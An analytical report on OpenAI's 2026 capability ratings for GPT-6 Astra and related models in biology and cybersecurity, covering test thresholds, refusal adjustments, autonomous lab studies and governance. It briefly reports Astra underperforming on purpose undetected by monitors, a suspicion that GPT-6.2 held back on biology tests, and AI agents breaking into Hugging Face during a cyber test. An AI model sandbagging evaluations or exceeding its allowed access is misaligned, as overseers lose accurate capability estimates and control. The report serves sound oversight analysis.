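Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that the system tested about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein in six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698, and produced 27% more. Their description shows that people did much of the work, although they call the system an autonomous laboratory.

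| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal and the limits on each experiment | People |
| Proposing mixtures and interpreting the results | GPT-5 |
| Checking that the robots could carry out each design | Software written by people |
| Writing the robots' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | People |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring the reactions | Robots |
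| Correcting unreliable solutions and buying new ingredients | People, partly in response to GPT-5's notes |
| Improving the DNA and the cell extract | People |
| Testing leading mixtures in small tubes | People, by hand |

The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes. In the robots' standard plates, the same mixture produced less than a tenth as much protein.

GPT-5's contribution is also difficult to separate from the researchers'. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model a computer, the internet and a copy of the best previous study. By then they had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that human oversight "was required for protocol improvements and reagent handling", and that the results cover only one protein and one system. When the team tried one of the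 mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced easily visible amounts of six.

Smith and colleagues found serious errors in only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds. This error rate excludes designs that software had already rejected for breaking the rules. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail this check.

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio also tried a robot in their cloning study. The robot, which its developers had optimised for this kind of cloning, turned a protocol in plain English into physical actions. It measured a 2.13-fold improvement from one of GPT-5's early variations, close to the 2.39-fold improvement that human scientists measured, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as they did. OpenAI suggests that the robot may need more precise liquid handling and temperature control, and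 that it did not reproduce some of the finer points of handling cells.

The automation route to Critical allows people to set up the equipment but not to intervene afterwards. Some of the human work at Ginkgo, such as loading the first batch of materials, might count as setup. Correcting solutions and improving the cell extract between rounds would be hard to count as setup. The robots also repeated one fixed procedure thousands of times, whereas making a biological threat would involve several different procedures and living material.

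The Ginkgo study did not test one important ability, writing protocols for laboratory robots, because the team chose to have Ginkgo's staff do it instead of GPT-5. GPT-5 had mostly failed SecureBio's laboratory robot task the previous August, and the study's success is not evidence that the model had overcome this weakness. Nor does the use of human programmers show that a newer model would need them.

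## September 2026 onwards: GPT-6 Astra rated High, not Critical, in biology

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, introduced Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and did not mention biology. In the system card, OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". The company based this conclusion on four tests for Critical, three of them new.

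OpenAI describes the High rating in two ways in the same card. In the summary, it says it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. In the biology section, it says it is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution and that further laboratory studies might change the rating. OpenAI's later statement that it had "determined" the GPT-6.2 models to be High comes from a similar summary, so "determined" may be standard summary wording rather than a sign of stronger evidence.

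### Three of four High tests above the threshold

OpenAI gave Astra the same four troubleshooting tests as GPT-5.6.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
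| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct answers, and on two if they don't. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated and is considering retiring both. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, so saturation does not undermine the High rating.

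TroubleshootingBench is an odd case of saturation because, without the adjustment, Astra answered fewer than half the questions correctly, almost the same as the 48.0% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models have stopped improving at that level, the remaining questions may be unusually hard or some may have disputed answers, but OpenAI does not say which.

Without those two tests, OpenAI would have only two left for High, and Astra's results on them conflict. Astra scores far above the threshold on the virology test but below the one on ProtocolQA, even with refusals counted as correct. The difference is not explained by one threshold being stricter, since both represent an expert at about the 80th percentile. It may come from the format, because the virology test lets the model choose among written statements, while ProtocolQA requires it to find the fault unaided.

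### How 16 refusals changed one result

OpenAI uses automated probes to find full and partial refusals in the High tests, then counts each one as a success, which gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to the additional refusals rather than to greater ability.

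Astra exceeded the 80% threshold on the tacit knowledge test only after OpenAI adjusted its score for refusals. Its unadjusted score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score of 90% is 54, so OpenAI counted 16 refusals as successes. The threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 questions right to reach it. Random guessing among four options would have added about four.

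OpenAI published a useful check on this in October, with a life science model called GPT-Rosalind-6. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this model has the same weights as Astra, with no extra training, but a different limit on what it will answer. The two models' scores on the 60 questions correspond to these counts:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Score | Adjusted score |
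|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 16 | 6 | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 47 | 4 | 9 | 78.3% | 85.0% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 12 fewer questions than Astra, got nine more right and got three more wrong. So about three-quarters of the extra answers were correct, whereas OpenAI assumed in its adjustment that all of them would be. The underlying model can apparently answer 47 to 51 of the questions correctly. OpenAI was probably right that Astra is at or above the threshold of 48, but the margin is at most three questions, compared with six under the adjusted score.

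The example also shows why adjusted scores are a poor way to track progress. Two models with identical weights differ by five points, and the one that refuses more scores higher. A model that refused every question would score 100%. The adjustment can only make a model look more capable, so for decisions about safeguards the error is on the cautious side. OpenAI could avoid the problem by running these tests on a helpful-only version of the model, as it does for most of the Critical-tier tests.

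### Four tests of biological design

All four Critical tests concern design, which OpenAI has named as one of the bottlenecks for experts. In each test, the model predicts the outcome of a harmless experiment that scientists have already done, and OpenAI compares the predictions with the laboratory measurements. The data for the three new tests are unpublished.

| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
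|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a viral shell package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | Which pairings of viral protein and receptor allow entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear next | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

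#### AAV capsid packaging

Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is a small virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Researchers often alter its shell, the capsid, and many altered versions no longer package DNA well. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, developed the test, which OpenAI first used in July. The model receives 5,000 capsid sequences with their measured packaging rates and predicts the rates for 1,100 others. It can write and run code and search the web.

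The measure is rank correlation, which compares the model's ordering of the 1,100 variants with the true ordering. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Errors in the predicted numbers affect the score only if they change the order. This is suitable because a researcher deciding which variants to make first mainly needs to know which are likely to be best.

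OpenAI gives a simple baseline of 0.288 from ESM-2, a freely available model trained on protein sequences. Astra scored 0.528 and the threshold is 0.600, so Astra covered about 77% of the distance from the baseline to the threshold. Astra came closer to the threshold on this test than on any other Critical test. With 1,100 variants, a score near 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of variants, so Astra's shortfall of 0.072 is unlikely to be due to chance.

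GPT-5.6 Sol had already come equally close to the threshold, so the result is no evidence that Astra is closer to Critical than its predecessor. But the choice of threshold matters, because both models would have crossed it if OpenAI had set it at 0.500. OpenAI says only that guidance from internal and external experts informed its preliminary choice of 0.600. It does not report what a specialist would score with the same data and ordinary software, which would show how much the model adds to an expert's own ability.

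#### SHP2 protein function

SHP2 is a well-studied human protein and not a threat in itself. Velocity Bio, which makes laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied measurements of how 411 single mutations affect the protein's activity under three sets of conditions. The model receives the results for about half the mutations and predicts the rest. OpenAI excluded well-known mutations from the scored half so that the model could not rely on published work.

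The score is R², the share of the variation in the real results that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average result every time scores 0. Astra averaged 0.40 over the three datasets, or 40% of the variation.

This is the only Critical test on which Astra clearly outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gain of 0.10 closed a third of Sol's gap to the threshold. The two models came out about two months apart. Two more gains of that size would reach the threshold, though extrapolating from two models is little more than a guess. The sample is also small, with roughly 205 mutations to predict, so the standard error for one dataset is about 0.05 and the helpful-only version's lower score may be noise.

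#### Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry

An academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells through ACE2, a cell-surface receptor. The measurements covered versions of ACE2 from 35 mammals. The model predicts and ranks measurements that OpenAI has held back. The original researchers introduced no new mutations and used particles that cannot reproduce.

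Astra, its helpful-only version and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 0.42 and 0.45, far below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI does not explain how it combines the parts of this composite score or what a simple method would score, so readers cannot tell whether 0.42 represents some skill or almost none. The test also covers only 105 pairings, from three viruses and 35 receptors, so a few unusual measurements could affect the result.

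#### Phage–plasmid co-evolution

The fourth test follows a phage as it evolves alongside plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry. Scientists sequenced both every day for 30 days. The model receives the results up to a given day and assigns a likelihood to every mutation that could appear afterwards. It can use specialist biology models, including the Evo family that the Stanford and Arc team used to design phages.

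The measure, negative log-likelihood, is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigned higher probabilities to the mutations that later occurred. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000 per mutation. Astra's score of 13.13 corresponds to about 1 in 500,000, and the helpful-only version's 12.58 to about 1 in 290,000.

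All these probabilities are tiny because there are so many possible mutations. A program with no knowledge of biology that spread its probability evenly over 500,000 candidates would also score about 13.1. OpenAI does not give the number of candidates, so it is unclear whether Astra did better than guessing evenly among them.

The threshold may also be hard to reach for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. OpenAI based it partly on a statistical forecast that uses mutations seen in other lines of the experiment, but as OpenAI describes the task, the model gets data only from the line it is predicting.

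### From four low scores to "not Critical"

OpenAI concludes that Astra is not Critical, and so does not need Critical-level safeguards, because none of the four scores crossed its threshold. This conclusion depends on where the thresholds are, how well the tests represent the danger, and whether the tests cover all of the Critical definition.

For each of the three new tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is "difficult". It set preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the thresholds and its methods as it learns more. It has not published the experts' answers. A score of 0.40 on SHP2 is fairly reassuring if most experts suggested thresholds near 0.60, but less so if their answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. OpenAI also does not say what it would conclude if a model crossed one threshold but not the other three.

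#### OpenAI's defence of the proxies

OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus task is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for, and that the phage task is not directly relevant because its viruses infect only bacteria. But like the retired proxies, both tasks let OpenAI test design skill safely, and because they use unpublished data, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

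OpenAI also argues that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, because the model gets half the data and has to predict only single changes. A model that does badly on this easier problem would presumably do worse on the harder one. OpenAI writes only that low performance "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

The argument is reasonable if the harder task requires the easier skill. Someone who cannot predict how one change will affect a protein will have trouble choosing a combination of changes without testing. But designers can test many candidates, as the Stanford and Arc team did with its phages, and need only a few to work.

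OpenAI's own research suggests that a model can fall short of these thresholds and still be good at protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that GPT-6 models can design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and general coding tools. In laboratory tests with a partner, Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialist models helped supply sequences and select the candidates, so the results are not due to GPT-6.2 alone. OpenAI also says its latest models matched or beat specialist ones on most of its computational tasks, which included ranking sequence changes by their effects on stability and binding.

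Ranking sequence changes is close to what the AAV and SHP2 tests measure. The research and the low scores are compatible if OpenAI set its thresholds well above what today's specialist software can do, which is consistent with ESM-2's score of 0.288 on the AAV test. A model that scores below such a threshold is not yet transformative, but it isn't necessarily weak. None of this shows that Astra is Critical, because a protein that binds to a harmless target is a very long way from a dangerous pathogen.

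#### Missing tests and hidden ability

None of the four tests covers the automation route to Critical. In them, the model makes predictions from data and doesn't plan or run laboratory work. OpenAI says it is expanding its assessment to "additional risk pathways" but doesn't name them. It therefore ruled out Critical on this route only by implication. The conclusion was probably correct, given how much work people still did in the study of GPT-5's automated laboratory, but that study used a model more than a year older than Astra.

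None of the four tests covers ideation either, although OpenAI lists it as a separate bottleneck. This gap weakens the rule-out less than the lack of an automation test does. If a threat requires both an idea and a design, a model that can help only with the idea is not enough by itself. But an expert who can already do the design work may need only the idea.

Low scores may also understate a model's ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately in some safety tests, the model could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI does not report that Astra held back on biology. However, its framework calls for a correction for deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI describes none for the four Critical tests.

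Refusals are a smaller problem here than in the High tests, because OpenAI reports helpful-only scores for the three new tests. The helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the ordinary Astra on two tests and slightly lower on the third, and remained far below any threshold, so refusals do not explain the low scores.

The determination for Astra is easier to inspect than any earlier one. It gives the measure and threshold for each test, uses real laboratory results, and replaces two seriously flawed tests. The four scores are moderately convincing evidence that Astra could not yet predict biology well enough to transform an expert's design work, but they are much weaker evidence about the other ways a model could meet the definition of Critical.

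### SecureBio's tests of Astra

SecureBio tested Astra before release with OpenAI's automated safeguards switched off, and also tested a helpful-only version. On the virology troubleshooting test, it measured 57.8%, the highest score it had seen, compared with 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking thirteen months earlier. On human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5%.

Astra scored lower than Sol on World-Class Biology, the test of rare expertise. OpenAI first published scores of 61.6% for Astra and 67.6% for Sol. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2% on 30 October because SecureBio had run Astra with web search and the comparison models without it. The correction widened the gap from 6.0 to 8.4 percentage points.

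These percentages exclude the questions that Astra refused, whereas OpenAI's adjusted scores count refusals as correct. Because Astra refuses often, the choice of method affects its score. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's own virology result would give about 60%, compared with 55.8% unadjusted and 63.1% adjusted.

Astra improved more on practical tasks. In one evaluation, an agent rebuilds published biological AI models from the papers describing them. The helpful-only Astra's rebuilt models averaged 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol's on the same six tasks. The two versions of Astra were also the first models to produce designable proteins within the time and computing limits of SecureBio's design task. The helpful-only Astra scored marginally above its predecessor on a test of whether a model could undermine DNA order screening, and SecureBio's experts were unsure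 whether its best answer would work in practice.

SecureBio's results suggest that Astra's knowledge of biology had largely levelled off while its ability to build and operate biological software was still growing. That ability matters for the expert route because some experts may mainly need help running design software. OpenAI included the findings in its card but did not say how they affected its judgment on Critical, which it explained using only its own four tests.

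### The models after Astra

OpenAI kept to the same biological level for its next major releases.

| Model | Date | Biological level | Evidence on Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | High | Four design tests, none above its threshold |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October 2026 | High | The same four tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | High | A set of Critical tests, with exploratory studies of ideation and laboratory automation |

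OpenAI also released several smaller models in this period. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, is an update on two of Astra's companion models. GPT-6.1 Terra followed later that month, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives its level only for cybersecurity. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, so the next flagship released publicly was GPT-6.2 Astra.

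#### GPT-Rosalind-6

GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of Astra that refuses less often, for organisations that OpenAI has approved. It refused 9.4% of the tacit knowledge questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and OpenAI says the model still refuses to help make biological weapons. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused 1.8%, so OpenAI became stricter with researchers while making their model more capable. OpenAI lists the same four Critical tests in the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum.

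Because the weights are identical, OpenAI had no reason to expect a different level. It changed who could get the fuller answers. Organisations must show a legitimate life science purpose, a credible use and control over access, and a qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment. These conditions should keep out most novices, who are the concern at the High level. The approved users are largely experts, the group for which the expert route was written, so for them OpenAI is relying on vetting and on its finding that the model is not Critical.

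OpenAI also published scores for useful research, measured at the largest reasoning budget it tried. Scores rose from 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to 49.6% for GPT-Rosalind-6 in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic data analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra training in the life sciences, while GPT-Rosalind-6 had none beyond Astra's, so the gains apparently come from the general model. They are far larger than any gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on the Critical tests. The two comparisons use different predecessors, but they fit SecureBio's finding that practical research ability was growing faster than biological prediction.

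#### GPT-6.2 and the first test of automation

OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 High, not Critical. thezvi summarises the changes since GPT-6 Astra as a slight decline on the High tests and a small net gain on the Critical ones. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 scored about 61% on virology troubleshooting, three points above GPT-6 Astra, but scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. When rebuilding published AI tools, the helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra reached 77.9% to 106.6% of their published performance, so its version outperformed the original on at least one task.

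OpenAI also began to study the parts of the Critical definition that it had left untested in September. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of four new exercises:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for it, which is enough to reveal only large differences between models.
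- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately, on the reasoning that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee.
- Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete with no guidance after the start. The project involved harmless organisms and would take several weeks in a real laboratory.
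- Two experts in pandemic science used a version without biological safeguards and tried to get it to suggest new biological threats.

Sequitur's exercise is the most direct published evidence on the automation route so far. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, in simulation and with the resources of an advanced facility. thezvi reports that Sequitur found large improvements, in contrast to the small changes on OpenAI's own tests. Simulation may overstate what the model could do with real equipment, because it leaves out many of the practical problems that people had to solve in GPT-5's automated laboratory, such as unreliable solutions.

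The exercise had no formal bearing on the rating. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift, so even a very high score would not have crossed one. The table of contents in OpenAI's card also lists the "additional informational assessments" under a separate heading from the tests for Critical. It is sensible to try out a new test before setting a threshold, but as of November 2026 OpenAI had still not named a result that would count as evidence of Critical capability by the automation route.

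The two experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and had trouble combining known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details, reasonably, because a list of the model's better ideas could be dangerous. This is the first published evidence on the ideation bottleneck, and it supports the rating. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. The user in the Critical definition is an expert with a detailed plan, who might get more out of the model.

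thezvi, who suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on the biology tests, says he would worry more about the biological rating if OpenAI were not already treating the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Part of that reassurance is sound. Stronger security against theft and closer monitoring inside the company protect a model whatever the danger. Filters that block help with cyberattacks do nothing about biology, however, and OpenAI's biological filters are still the ones it designed for a High model.

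OpenAI seems to expect a future model to reach Critical. In a passage that thezvi quotes and takes to be about biology, the company says it is "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold". It is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards. OpenAI gave a similar warning about High in February 2025, five months before it first treated a model as High.

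## A Critical rating in practice: Astra's cybersecurity case

OpenAI's first Critical rating, which it gave Astra for cybersecurity, is the best available guide to how the company might handle a model that reached Critical in biology.

### Four weeks from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It called the tests preliminary and did not yet rate the model Critical.

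OpenAI was already slowing some of its work for another reason. In July, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it made its research systems more secure. In September OpenAI linked this pause to the incident, so the pause is not a good measure of how much a Critical rating slows work.

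In response to the finding of 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements but that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay paused for as long as it took to comply, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

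OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. A small group of testers got fuller access, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more people who defend computer systems.

### The evidence for the cyber rating

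A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

Astra got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

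The most persuasive evidence came from laboratory tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts told the model to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both products and produced working attacks. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

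This is strong evidence, but it does not obviously meet every part of the definition, which refers to "many" systems rather than two products. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

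OpenAI rated the model Critical anyway, so it was willing to infer a broad capability from a few clear successes. That seems right, because a model that can break into two major products without help can probably break into others, and waiting for it to do so would only delay the safeguards.

### Uncertainty about Critical was enough for action

In 2025, OpenAI treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to designate ChatGPT agent High, but not Critical. In August 2026, it acted on uncertainty at the Critical level too. Without making a formal designation, it tightened controls and stopped the work that did not meet them.

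OpenAI had described a similar policy in its Frontier Governance Framework that May. It wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It did not limit this policy to the High level.

Taken literally, however, "cannot rule out" would apply to every advanced model, because OpenAI regards every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. On 7 August it said that Astra's performance was strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted on positive evidence of unusual ability, short of proof.

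By that standard, OpenAI's treatment of Astra in biology was consistent. All four scores on the Critical tests were below their thresholds, so there was no comparable warning sign. But the biological tests are much less likely to produce one, because breaking into software in a laboratory is very similar to breaking into it elsewhere, whereas predicting how a harmless protein behaves is only one part of what an expert would need to develop a new pathogen. OpenAI had no Critical test of Astra for the automation route, so no score could have provided a warning sign there.

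OpenAI argues in its Frontier Governance Framework that low scores on some tests can help rule out a capability, although a high score does not establish that the model has it. This makes sense only if the expert needs the model to supply the skill being tested, and some experts might instead need an idea or help with specialist software.

### Biology has no safe equivalent of the final test

OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a confirmed rating. It could do this because a computer attack is relatively safe to test. Experts can run the target on an isolated machine, see whether the attack works, and tell the manufacturer how to fix the flaw.

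The equivalent test of the expert route in biology would be to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen with the model's help, which no responsible company could do. Stopping at a written design would still create dangerous information, and nobody would know whether the design worked. "Cannot rule out" may therefore be the strongest finding OpenAI ever makes on the expert route. If OpenAI required a demonstration like the one in cybersecurity, it might never rate a model Critical by that route, however capable the model was.

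OpenAI has not explained what evidence would replace a demonstration. A good candidate is a trial in which experts work on difficult but harmless design problems with and without the model, and laboratories then test their designs. This would measure uplift directly, which OpenAI's four tests do not, but it would not show whether the same skills would produce something dangerous.

The automation route is easier to test. A model could run a complete process in a real automated laboratory using a harmless organism, with no one allowed to intervene after setup. Success would show most of the ability in the definition without creating a threat. Sequitur Research's simulated project for GPT-6.2 was a step towards such a test.

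Astra's release also weakens the case against taking Critical-level precautions in biology. One reason to demand strong evidence for a Critical rating is that a mistaken one could force OpenAI to stop developing a model, but OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of saying that it might be Critical. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of monitored work, and it reports considerable delays to research. These burdens are still far smaller than those of an indefinite halt. They might be greater in biology, because OpenAI would have to develop some safeguards from scratch.

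### Whether OpenAI followed its own rules

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not completely stop developing Astra. On 7 August it presented its new controls as a way for "further development of this model" to continue safely, and some training continued under them.

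Whether this was a breach depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI could argue that it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, when the new safeguards were in place. Before then, Astra was a model that might reach Critical, and the framework requires additional safeguards for such a model but not a halt. A stricter reader could reply that Astra's abilities did not change on the day OpenAI confirmed them. On that view, work on a Critical model continued in August while OpenAI was still deciding what protections the model needed.

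Although the wording favours OpenAI, the stricter reading better serves the rule's purpose, because a company that can continue development until it finishes its assessment has a reason to finish slowly. OpenAI made its concern public within a day and acted on it immediately, which makes bad faith unlikely. It did not discuss the halt rule in its announcements in August and on 1 September. It wrote only that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release.

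The Astra case supports thezvi's objection that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI based its warning on tests of a model it had already built and mentioned no earlier forecast that Astra would reach that level. It also had to improve the security of its research systems after the model had the dangerous ability.

#### No published Critical standard

The framework's appendix on safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI has since published a good deal about how it protected Astra, including a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the full report, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the protections were sufficient for release.

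These documents describe what OpenAI did for one model. They do not set a general standard for what protections every Critical model must have or how well each must work. The rule requires OpenAI to have "specified" the controls but not to publish them, so an internal document could satisfy it. Outsiders cannot check whether such a document existed before development continued.

Even a complete standard for cybersecurity would not cover biology, because OpenAI attaches a separate halt rule to each area. OpenAI has announced no Critical-level safeguards for biology, so the framework would require a halt if its next model reached Critical in that area. The Astra case suggests that OpenAI might instead stop only some of the work and design the safeguards while the rest continued.

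#### The unfinished revision

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

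Six weeks later OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as saying it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The guidelines cover preventing harmful behaviour during training and containing and monitoring models, but not internal use or public release. On 18 November OpenAI published a broader account of its safeguards, from research to release.

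OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by then, so the biological thresholds of April 2025 still apply. The company commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review does not have to change it.

OpenAI's announced plans mainly concern models that act without permission. This priority is understandable after the Hugging Face incident, but it does not address the main weaknesses of the Critical tier in biology, which are that OpenAI has not defined "expert" or "novel" and has not stated what result would count as reaching the level by the automation route.

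OpenAI has shown some signs of progress on biology outside the revision. It held a two-day workshop on its four Critical-level scenarios with 25 specialists, including virologists and synthetic biologists. It now lists five bottlenecks to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. The specialists also helped it extend an unpublished list of possible safeguards for future models.

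### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a second document with biological capability levels, and it explains how the company meets its legal obligations. In California, it serves as the frontier AI framework required by the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the European Union, it is the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and another, based in Ireland, is responsible for it in the EU.

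The document has three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI copied the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word into Tiers 2 and 3.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
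| Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | No level | Tier 1 |
| Enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | High | Tier 2 |
| Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or automates a biological one | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Consequence at the top level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified Critical safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
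| Routine review | At least once a year | At least once every 12 months |

A model that OpenAI rates High should therefore be in Tier 2, and one it rates Critical in Tier 3. OpenAI was still using the same biological definitions in May 2026, more than a year after adopting them.

The lower harm threshold fits these tiers poorly. Suppose a model enables an expert to make a new agent that could kill a few hundred people. That is a serious risk under the legal document, but the agent may not be dangerous enough for Tier 3, and Tier 2 covers only help to novices. Read literally, the tiers might place the model in Tier 1, along with models barely more useful than a search engine. Tiers 2 and 3 also mention only biological and chemical threats, so the nuclear and radiological risks in the category's name have no tier of their own. OpenAI says it is still researching how to assess them.

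The legal document's scope is also narrower, which matters for a Critical model. Its risk assessment applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. That second condition would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to develop a pathogen. The Preparedness Framework addresses this danger more directly by requiring safeguards during development, but it is voluntary.

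The legal document is stricter about changes than the Preparedness Framework, requiring OpenAI to publish any material update within 30 days, with its reasons. OpenAI's 2025 change log for the framework left out several changes to the biological thresholds. If the company changes the Critical definition again and makes the same change to Tier 3, it should have to explain the decision publicly.

### Which safeguards would carry over to biology

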